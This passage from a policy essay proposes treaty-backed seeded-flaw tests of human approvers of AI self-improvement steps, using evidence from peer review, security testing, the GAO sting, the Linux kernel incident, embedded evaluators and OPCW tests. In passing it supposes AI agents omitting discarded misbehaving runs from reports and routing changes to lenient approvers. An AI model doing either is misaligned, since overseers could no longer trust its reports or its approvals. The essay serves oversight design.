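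The participants' own explanations suggest why. Many in the uninstructed group said they had focused on other things, such as the code's structure and readability, and three didn't think finding the MD5 problem was their job. Among people who had the instruction and still missed MD5, the usual reason was that they didn't know enough about it, which an instruction can't fix. While preparing the experiment, Braz and colleagues also tried the code on two professional security engineers, who each found both vulnerabilities. The volunteers' results may somewhat overstate how often reviewers catch such flaws, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end.

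A developer could therefore multiply its catch rate in an afternoon by telling approvers which flaw classes to look for. The inspectorate should welcome this if the developer gives the instruction all year, because approvers really will catch more flaws. But if the developer gives it only when it expects a test, the inspectorate can infer little about the rest of the year from the catch rate.

General training seems to help much less. The evidence comes from peer review, in which scientists examine a paper before a journal publishes it. Medical researchers have planted errors in papers to test reviewers since at least the 1990s, including in a 1998 experiment by Godlee and colleagues. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes the controlled trials, reporting that reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and that training helped little.

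One of the biggest trials, published by Schroter and colleagues in 2008, used three papers on medical experiments. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the researchers removed the authors' names, added nine major errors to each paper, and enlisted 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the nine on average. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to about 3, depending on the paper, with between 418 and 522 reviewers examining each one. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, covered four trials of workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reviews. However, results varied considerably between the trials, and the quality of a review is not quite the same measure as the number of errors the reviewer catches.

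An inspectorate shouldn't use 2.6 out of 9 to forecast how many flawed changes approvers would let through. A peer reviewer who finds two fatal errors has good reason to stop looking and recommend rejection. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, she would find at least one about 95% of the time. Real catches aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but she still has many more chances to catch a major error in a paper with nine than a flaw in a self-improvement step with one, so the catch rates for the two aren't comparable.

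### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Giving reviewers an AI-written review does not always raise their catch rate. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of the issues. So did reviewers who started from a ChatGPT review, although ChatGPT had already pointed out 42% on average. They kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found barely any other planted issues.

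In another version, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue and told participants an AI had produced it. Participants usually kept the whole list, but they took about as long as people who reviewed the code from scratch, because they had to check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

These results are of limited use for predicting what happens at a frontier developer in 2026. Most of the planted issues were problems such as duplicated code and poor documentation. Roughly a fifth of the issues in Java and a third in Python involved wrong behaviour. AI reviewers have also become much better since then. In the same year as the study, OpenAI was working on AI critics that looked for bugs people had inserted into code, so at least one frontier developer has already used planted flaws to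 test AI reviewers.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71. The worst caught 30, about the share that human reviewers found in the medical papers, though the errors were different, so this is only a rough comparison. Together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

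Omissions therefore deserve their own flaw class. An agent's report on a safety experiment might leave out that the agent discarded the runs in which the model misbehaved, yet every sentence in the report could be true. If AI assistants catch most other flaws but miss this kind, the process needs a human to catch it. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the 71 may have come with many wrong complaints.

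### Rare flaws and frequent seeding

In nearly all of these experiments, a large share of the items people reviewed contained a planted defect. Serious flaws in real self-improvement steps are presumably much rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed that people searching a series of images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

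One plausible reason is the threshold shift described earlier, in which people who expect few flaws demand more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner.

The rule for setting that threshold gives an idea of how much the shift alone could matter. For the same approver as before, with a *d′* of 2.5 and misses 25 times as bad as false alarms, the results are:

| Share of changes with a serious flaw | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
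|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 91% | 13% |

Suppose 1 in 1,000 changes has a real flaw, and inspectors plant another 50 flaws among every 1,000 changes. About 1 in 20 changes will then be flawed. The inspectors will measure a catch rate of about 91%, which will be accurate only while they keep planting flaws. If they stop and the reviewer realises it, the rate will fall to 41%. Reviewers don't set their thresholds by solving equations, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions, but Wolfe and colleagues found that catch rates moved in the same direction.

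Airports use the same effect to keep screeners alert. The X-ray software mentioned earlier, *threat image projection*, adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional and records a hit. If she lets the bag through, it shows her what she missed. A screener who might otherwise never see a threat in her career now sees them regularly, which gives her a reason to keep looking, and her supervisors get a running hit rate.

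An AI developer would find this harder to copy, because an expert may need days to write a convincing flaw into a training change, whereas software can add a picture of a gun to the image of a bag instantly and at almost no cost. Immediate feedback would also be harder to give. Telling a screener that she missed a gun helps her look out for guns, and there are plenty of other pictures to test her with. But if an approver learns how a planted flaw worked, she can tell her colleagues, which leaves the inspectors with one flaw fewer to use.

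Nobody seems to have measured how approvers' catch rates change in the months after inspectors leave and stop planting flaws, which an inspectorate that tests only now and then would need to know. In a single-session experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found a sign that alertness fades after one correct task, but it rests on very few people. Across all the tasks, a visible failure made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

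Until someone measures the difference, it is sensible to assume that reviewers catch a larger share of flaws during frequent seeding than when no test is running. An inspectorate that can't seed permanently could run occasional tests with very few flaws among many changes. This would disturb the approvers less but take much longer to produce a usable catch rate.

### Review load in 2026

Participants in an experiment have only a handful of changes to review and no other work, while approvers have a queue that AI is making longer.

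*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). Within ten months, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Because the number of active developers also grew, total volume roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

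The company coped mainly by handing review over to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

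A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But suppose reviewers catch half of the flaws in changes they comment on and none in the others. Human review would then have caught about 20% of all flaws at the start and about 10% at the end, even if reviewers were just as skilled. An agreement that required a human decision on every change would bring the share with human review back to 100% on paper, but it wouldn't give reviewers any more time.

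Some evidence points the other way. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were later reversed, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious defects, one might expect its decline to show up in these measures. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects. That limitation is especially serious here because developers reverse a change when somebody notices that it has broken something, whereas a data filter that lets a safety test's questions into the training data breaks nothing and makes the next model's results look better.

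The company sells customer-support software and gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, so it is neither a frontier AI developer nor a typical business. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for purely human work.

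*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked at leading open-source AI projects. As code output rose, the amount of human review comment per line fell, and it was far lower for accounts belonging to fleets of automated agents. The paper also collected remarks from inside the frontier companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model writes it.

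Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless, and that companies can't properly comply with the red line on self-improvement that way. They propose that auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. This questioning would complement a catch rate, because an approver can understand a change well and still miss a defect in it, or spot a defect by luck without understanding the change.

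Seeded-flaw tests therefore need a realistic workload. A catch rate measured when an approver has ten changes to review is weak evidence of how well that approver catches flaws with the usual forty. Inspectors should record the number and length of the changes each approver reviews during the test and compare both with an ordinary week.

### A fictitious study before three ethics boards

All the reviewers described so far, except He and colleagues' developers and the open-source contributors, knew they were taking part in research or had agreed to do so. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested institutional review boards without their knowledge. These boards are the committees that decide whether an experiment on human beings may go ahead, and many are private companies that charge for their reviews.

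The request came from a committee of the House of Representatives. BioWorld reported that Bart Stupak, a committee member, said the committee wanted to know whether boards were "rubber stamping research studies". The committee also wondered whether researchers were shopping around for boards that approved studies quickly and cheaply.

GAO's investigators invented a company, a doctor and a surgical product named Adhesiabloc. They based their study plan on a real product that the US Food and Drug Administration had withdrawn from the market, and submitted the plan to three boards, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. The plan involved pouring a litre of Adhesiabloc into a woman's abdomen after surgery. The investigators supported it with counterfeit documents, according to GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009).

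Two boards refused to approve the study. Their members called it junk and one of the riskiest they had seen, the Associated Press reported, so they had evidently read it and objected to the flaw. The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado Springs, approved it unanimously and described the plan in its minutes as probably very safe. Since all three reviewed the same study, the different outcomes must be due to the boards or to luck, not to how hard the flaw was to find. An inspectorate would likewise rule out differences in difficulty by sending identical changes to several developers.

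Kutz (2009), who directed GAO's special investigations, presented the results to a House subcommittee as evidence that the system was vulnerable to unethical manipulation. The results support that claim, because the system is vulnerable if any board would approve such a study, but they don't show how common such boards are. With one approval in three attempts, the share of boards that would approve the study could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval, if the three had been a random sample). The two refusals are also weak evidence of good review in general, since a board could reject a study with dangers this obvious and still miss subtler ones.

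Stupak's worry about shopping around also applies to AI developers. A manager in a hurry, or an AI agent that has learned which approvers sign quickly, could send changes to the most lenient available approver. An average catch rate over all approvers would hide this. Inspectors would have to let the developer's normal system decide who gets each planted change, and check whether lenient approvers receive more than their share.

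The sting led Coast to announce in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast had earlier made its own accusation in a statement carried in CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, saying that it had discovered on March 6 that the study was fraudulent, that the fraud violated federal and state law, and that Coast had a legal duty to report it.

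## The legal right to run the test inside a developer

GAO was accused of breaking the law after its sting, even though it had the backing of Congress. An international inspectorate would be in a much weaker position because it has no parliament behind it. In most countries, an inspector who secretly inserted a defective change into a company's systems under an engineer's name would risk prosecution for computer crime, so someone has to authorise the deception in advance.

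### From the treaty to the approver

A treaty normally binds only states. In an agreement on AI self-improvement, each state would promise to let the inspectorate run seeded-flaw tests on developers in its territory, and would then have to make that promise binding in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly obliges its members to pass laws that extend its ban to people and companies, and the United States did so in 1998. Under the American law, officials first ask a site's owner to consent to an inspection and seek a court warrant if the owner refuses.

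The law of the *host state*, the country in which the inspected developer works, would have to compel the developer to take the test and penalise refusal. It would also have to protect everyone who takes part, by providing that a planted change is not fraud or unauthorised access as long as the inspectors follow the rules. Without that protection, a developer that failed the test could take action against the inspectors, as Coast did.

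The developer would then have its own duties, such as keeping a register of its approval gates and naming a few senior people who would know about each test. The law requires the test, so these people can't veto it, but they do consent to its details. For example, they might reject a particular seeded change as too dangerous, or ask the inspectors to avoid the week of a product launch.

Everyone else is told, perhaps in the employment contract and again once a year, that tests may occur at any time and what the inspectors will record. This is weak consent, since an engineer who objects can only look for another job. It is still better than none, but some countries would require more. German works councils, for example, have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance. It would help to forbid the developer from disciplining approvers over test scores, because frightened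 approvers would probably refuse more changes to protect themselves.

### What the clause must settle

These rules would be one workable set:

| Matter | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Developers | All developers above a set level of model capability or computing power, including those that use their best models only internally |
| Approval gates | Every point at which a self-improvement step can go ahead, whatever the developer calls it |
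| Frequency | Several tests a year, on dates the inspectorate picks |
| Notice | A general notice to all staff, and details only to the few who run the test |
| Access | Inspectors see the decisions, the reasons and the approvers' workload |
| Secrets | Inspectors work on the developer's premises and leave designs there |
| Damage | The inspectorate pays if the developer followed the agreed safety plan, and the developer pays if it did not |
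| Stopping seeded changes | No seeded change may enter a real training run, even with an approver's signature |

The treaty should define the review gates it covers by what a change does. If it covered only what a developer labels a "self-improvement review", the developer could send awkward changes through "routine maintenance" and keep a small, excellent team at the labelled gate.

The duty to stop seeded changes matters most, because an approval can start a training run within minutes. If 10,000 chips trained for three days on data that inspectors had deliberately contaminated before anyone noticed, the wasted computing would cost $1.44 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, and the delay might cost far more. It would be worse if nobody noticed and a model trained on that data went into use. The clause should make one named person responsible for the stop and require the developer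 to rehearse it with a harmless change before each test.

### Penetration tests at European banks

The European Union already makes some companies undergo a test that deceives their staff. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Articles 26 and 27 require some of these firms to have *threat-led penetration testing*, in which testers imitate the methods of criminals or hostile states and try to break into the live systems that run the firm's critical services.

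Financial authorities choose which firms must do this, based on how much a failure would hurt the financial system and how exposed the firm's technology is. The largest banks and central market infrastructure, such as clearing houses, are the most likely to be chosen, while the smallest firms are exempt. A chosen firm must run a test at least every three years, unless its authority sets a different interval.

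A small control team inside the firm manages the test and hides it from the *blue team*, the employees who defend the systems. The firm works out which services the testers should attack, and the authority must validate that scope. Test managers from the authority follow the whole exercise. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks. If an employee discovers that the attack is a test, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority must approve. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens real damage. After the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders it was a test, and they go through it again with the testers.

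DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise, a good reputation and insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. Some firms may use their own employees as testers but must hire outsiders for every third test, and the most important banks must always use outsiders. Requiring outside testers is the right principle for AI developers too, though an inspectorate would go further and itself choose the people who write the flaws.

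At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, not that the firm is secure. A bank whose defenders noticed nothing for twelve weeks can still get one if it ran the test properly and planned its repairs. The attestation is meant to let authorities elsewhere in the EU recognise the test, so that a bank operating in several countries doesn't have to repeat it in each one.

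Most of this would carry over to approval gates, but three years is too long an interval, because a frontier developer will replace its models many times in that period and probably most of its approval process. Mutual recognition would also be harder. EU authorities can accept one another's attestations because they apply the same regulation under the same court. The US and Chinese governments would probably not accept each other's word that a domestic developer had been tested honestly, so the inspectorate would have to sign the attestation itself.

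The control team's motives also differ. A bank expects real criminals to attack, so it benefits from learning where it is weak. A developer under the agreement mostly wants to pass the test, and its control team will be tempted to warn the approvers.

### The Linux kernel patches

Researchers at the University of Minnesota ran something close to a seeded-flaw test in August 2020, without any of these arrangements. They sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing equipment. They used invented names and did not ask the people in charge of the kernel for permission. They said they planned to reveal each flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the patch, before the flaw could enter the code.

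The university's ethics board decided that the experiment was not research on human beings, although it tested whether human reviewers would notice a flaw. The kernel's maintainers disagreed. In April 2021 more poor patches arrived from the same research group, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment and barred the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

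In May 2021 the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, published a report on the affair, which it called a "breach-of-trust incident" in the title. According to the report, developers went back over 435 changes that people at the university had contributed over the years. They found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Most of the remaining 47 either no longer mattered or had errors that later changes had already fixed.

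The experiment consisted of five patches, but the maintainers re-examined 435 because they no longer believed the researchers about which patches were planted. If two or three senior maintainers had agreed to the test and held a list of the planted patches from the start, they could have checked that list in an afternoon.

The board reported that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. Jonathan Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN.net, gave a more complicated account. One of the five patches was an ordinary fix that the researchers sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was meant to be flawed but turned out to be correct. Maintainers accepted none of the three patches with real bugs, but the bugs were not always the reason. An inspectorate that required approvers to point to the defect would therefore have recorded fewer than three catches.

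### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier AI developers have nothing like DORA's tests, but since autumn 2026 some have let outsiders work in their offices. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would verify safety controls, report incidents and assess a company's model-training processes, including its approval gates. They would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

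Within days, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed an open letter on what such a promise should mean, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for independent evaluators, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, as much access as highly privileged employees have, and several organisations with different expertise at each company.

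Anthropic began in October with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts its size at six people. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of one of these pilots, from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, fall well short of the letter on access and publication:

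| | The letter | Transluce's six-week pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems, data and tools as senior staff who assess risks | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Conversations | Candid, one-on-one talks with relevant staff | No such right in the published terms |
| Publication | Short-term redactions for a few listed reasons | OpenAI may ask to redact any non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
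| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None at all |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. But it can report which requests OpenAI declined, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, an outside safety researcher, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme as voluntary but concluded that it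 did not meet Altman's pledge.

Even if OpenAI granted everything in the letter, evaluators would need separate permission to deceive staff before they could run a seeded-flaw test. An employee's access lets someone read the approval log and perhaps submit a change. It doesn't cover knowingly submitting a broken change under a colleague's name to see whether another colleague notices, and companies dismiss people for doing that. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's published terms include permission for this kind of deception.

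Embedded evaluators could still prepare for the test by listing the approval gates, counting the changes each approver handles, and working out where a planted change would have to be stopped. A developer could also volunteer for the test and ask them to run it now.

### The objection from banking law

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison overlooks the most important feature of bank supervision, the examiners' legal power to intervene. CNBC reported her criticism, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Examiners at a large American bank can order it to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate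 and report, but would have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. If the company also picks the evaluators and decides what they see, Hill said, they look much like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, confirmed that evaluators have no veto, but he thought they could force a company to make an informed decision. Hill conceded that bank examiners have missed major collapses and grown too close to the banks they watch, and that constant supervision costs small firms relatively more than large ones.

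Hill's objection involves two powers, which a seeded-flaw test requires at different stages. Inspectors need the power to compel a developer to take the test, since otherwise the developers with the worst approvers will be the first to decline. They can measure a catch rate without the power to shut down a training run, but somebody needs that power afterwards, or a failed test will change nothing. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, calls an audit without consequences "audit washing", according to 凤凰网.

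Hill also pointed out that bank examiners apply detailed rules, while no comparable rules define what a frontier developer is forbidden to do. The human-approval rule would be one such rule if the treaty also set a pass mark.

Evaluators now depend on the company to invite them back, which is another weakness that compulsion would remove. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will ruin his chances of both future evaluations and a job at the company. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, cannot deal with this pressure. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry wouldn't need an invitation. Its inspectors might still hope for jobs at the developer, so the treaty should make them wait some years before taking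 one.

### The companies' case

Developers have good reasons to be cautious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators a great deal and have them publish their evidence and conclusions without the sensitive details. The drawback became clear three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

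Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A pilot of a few weeks is a defensible way to start. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The solution is to write some standards, and a treaty clause would be one.

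Companies also have security reasons to object to a seeded-flaw test. Developers train their staff to treat suspicious code as a possible attack, so a planted flaw could set off an investigation that takes engineers away from real threats. The DORA model handles this well because a member of the control team can quietly call off the investigation. Sabotage is a more serious worry. If foreign inspectors may insert defective changes into a developer's systems, a hostile government has a strong reason to recruit one. The inspectorate should therefore never have direct access to the approval queue. The developer's control team should insert each seeded change, after checking that it contains the declared flaw and nothing else.

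Neither company rejects compulsory oversight in principle. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that AI companies can't check their own homework and that Anthropic wants to work with government on a solution. National laws may also come before any treaty. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A legislature already writing an audit law could add seeded-flaw tests to it, which would give the host state the second link of the chain before negotiations start.

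### Inspection rights in AI treaty proposals

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern other violations. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, including inspections of AI developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three rely on security features in AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. These methods could reveal that a developer trained a model it shouldn't have, but they would reveal little about whether the engineer who approved an allowed change had read it.

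A published draft treaty that would ban research towards artificial superintelligence comes closer to granting this right. Its inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors permanently inside selected high-risk organisations, and member states would have to help. The list of inspection methods is open-ended, but inspectors who relied on it to seed flaws would probably fail if a developer resisted. The draft grants these powers to uncover forbidden research, whereas a seeded-flaw test measures how well people review permitted work. States also tend to read inspection powers narrowly, and few would accept that permission to place auditors in an organisation allows inspectors to deceive its staff.

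None of these proposals clearly allows the test. A short clause could permit it: "The inspectorate may arrange for changes with known defects to be submitted at any covered approval gate without the approvers' knowledge, provided that no such change can enter a training run." The host state's law would have to include the same permission, along with the protections for those who carry out the test.

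## Who writes the flaws and how they are planted safely

Even if the law allows inspectors to plant defects, writing a convincing one takes inside knowledge. Suppose a foreign inspector wants to plant a defect that leaks a safety test's questions into a developer's training data. She needs to know which tests the developer uses, where it stores them, how its filters work, and how its AI agents usually describe their changes. The developer wants to keep much of this from competitors, and its government may want to keep it from her country in particular.

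An outsider who doesn't know the developer's systems can write only a textbook flaw. Approvers may recognise it as an outsider's work because the code doesn't follow the company's naming habits. The flaw may also be harmless. For example, it might add test questions to the data when a later step, unknown to the outsider, removes them. The developer's own engineers would make neither mistake, but their employer wants a high catch rate, which gives them a reason to plant flaws that are easy to catch.

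### How chemical weapons inspectors test laboratories

The closest international precedent comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors collect samples at chemical plants, storage depots and places where someone may have used chemical weapons, and outside laboratories analyse them. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests to get this work. In each test, the laboratory has to identify chemicals that chemists elsewhere have added to samples.

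The OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, run the tests with help from two laboratories in member states. One prepares the samples and the other helps evaluate the answers. A South Korean and a Spanish laboratory did this for the 58th test, which ended in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In the 56th, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the results. OPCW (2025) lists two Russian laboratories and a Chinese one among the participants, and all three got the top grade. States that trust each other very little will therefore let each other's defence laboratories prepare their tests, partly because the British chemists could do so without learning any Russian secrets.

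The assisting laboratories can't compete in the test they help to run, though they must still analyse the samples. They get an A for doing the job properly, under rules that OPCW (1997) adopted in its first year. Otherwise they would miss a grade they need. A laboratory can count only one such A among its last three results, so it can't avoid real tests by always volunteering. OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), since replaced, also hid the participants' names from the evaluators. Laboratories used code numbers and had to write in English so that their language would not identify them.

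Participants have 15 days and must support each identification with at least two analytical techniques, under OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). They gain a point for each chemical they identify and lose one for each they miss. The Secretariat converts the points into a letter, because tests differ too much for adding up scores to be fair. The 58th test had seven added chemicals and 25 regular participants:

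| Grade | What the laboratory did | Number of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every chemical | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 8 |
| C | Identified more than half | 3 |
| D | Missed more than it identified | 2 |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there, or reported late | 0 |

A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals and still got a D, because its data weren't good enough to support any of them.

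A laboratory fails the OPCW's test if it reports a single false positive. In the 57th test, an Algerian police laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but reported another that was not there, and OPCW (2025) gave it an F. The rule makes sense for chemical weapons because a false report could lead states to accuse an innocent government of using nerve gas, but an approver who wrongly stops a change to an AI system usually just delays it. If an AI inspectorate copied the rule, a developer with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 80 clean changes without failing.

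OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out how laboratories currently gain and lose designation, which is permission to analyse real samples. A laboratory must be accredited for this kind of analysis and have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be three A's or two A's and a B. Once designated, it normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in both cases stops sending it real samples. In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries held designation, four of them under suspension.

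The Algerian laboratory went through most of this in five years. It got a D in 2021, then a B and two A's, and by August 2024 OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) listed it among 30 laboratories. It got a B in the 56th test and the F in the 57th. It is missing from the March 2026 list, probably because of the F, though the list gives no reason.

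Any laboratory that makes an error must report the cause and the remedy before it may take another test, but this doesn't always fix the problem. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted a report missed the same chemical. Nine of the 16 took the next test, which included a compound from the same chemical family, and at least seven of them missed that one too, though the two compounds may have required different methods. An AI inspectorate should therefore plant flaws of the same class again after a developer says it has fixed the weakness.

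The OPCW has an easier job than an AI inspectorate would. It can send every laboratory the same material, and the laboratories want the status that a good grade brings. They also work for the inspectors, whereas a developer's approvers work for the company under inspection.

### Five possible authors

A developer's real changes have no neutral equivalent of a chemical sample, so whoever writes flaws for them must either see the developer's designs or work without seeing them. The ratings in this table are judgments, because no inspectorate has yet used any of these flaw writers.

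| Author | Realism | Independence | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate | Low, unless it sees the designs | High | Low, or very high if it sees the designs |
| The host state's authority | Medium | Medium: independent of the company, but not of the country | Low: secrets stay in the country |
| Embedded evaluators | Fairly high | Medium: depends on who picks and pays them | Medium: a few outsiders learn the designs |
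| A walled-off team at the developer | Very high | Low | None outside the company |
| An automatic tool that both sides have examined | High for simple flaws, low for subtle ones | High, if both sides can confirm which version runs | Low: only the tool reads the designs |

The inspectorate could write more realistic flaws by hiring people who used to work at frontier developers, but their knowledge would be out of date within months, and their old employers would probably object. Giving the inspectorate current designs would make the flaws realistic, but it would also make its offices a prime target for spies.

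A government authority can use citizens with security clearances, but the government may see the developer as a national asset and want it to pass. Even if the authority is scrupulous, a rival state cannot know that.

The people who write flaws should not be the people who interview staff. Embedded evaluators have the advantage of already working inside the company, but they also depend on employees talking to them candidly, which the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked for. An engineer who learns that an evaluator planted a flaw she missed may be less open with that evaluator afterwards.

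The developer's own engineers would write the best flaws. Isolating them from the rest of the company would require at least a separate manager, separate communication channels and pay that doesn't depend on the company's results. Even then, an engineer could sympathise with former colleagues or write flaws that are slightly too obvious.

A simpler, earlier form of the automatic tool is mutation testing, a software engineering method in which a program makes small random edits to code to see whether the existing checks catch them. A tool like this could run on the developer's premises, read the latest changes and produce flawed copies without any outsider seeing the originals. It would work well for simple flaws such as a reversed comparison or a missing line. Falsifying an experiment so that the results look normal would probably take an AI model, and inspectors can't read a model to check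 what it will do, as they can with an ordinary program. A model that reliably wrote flaws that experts miss would also be very useful for sabotage, so the inspectorate would have to guard it as closely as the designs.

### Drawing the flaws by lot

Dividing the work among several authors works better than giving it all to one. The inspectorate could publish a list of flaw classes, decide how many flaws of each class a test needs, and draw the details at random. Authors with clearance to see the designs would then write the flaws on the developer's premises.

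Suppose the draw gives "approval gate 4, second week of March, safety-test data leaking into training". An embedded evaluator writes the change, and an engineer from the walled-off team confirms that it contains that flaw and no other. This assigns writing and checking to different people, as the OPCW does. The inspectorate receives their signed statement but never sees the code.

The lottery stops authors from writing only the classes that approvers catch most easily, which would inflate the catch rate. It does not control how hard a flaw is to catch within its class. For example, an author can plant a leak of test questions through a file called "safety_test_answers" or through a folder whose purpose takes half an hour to work out.

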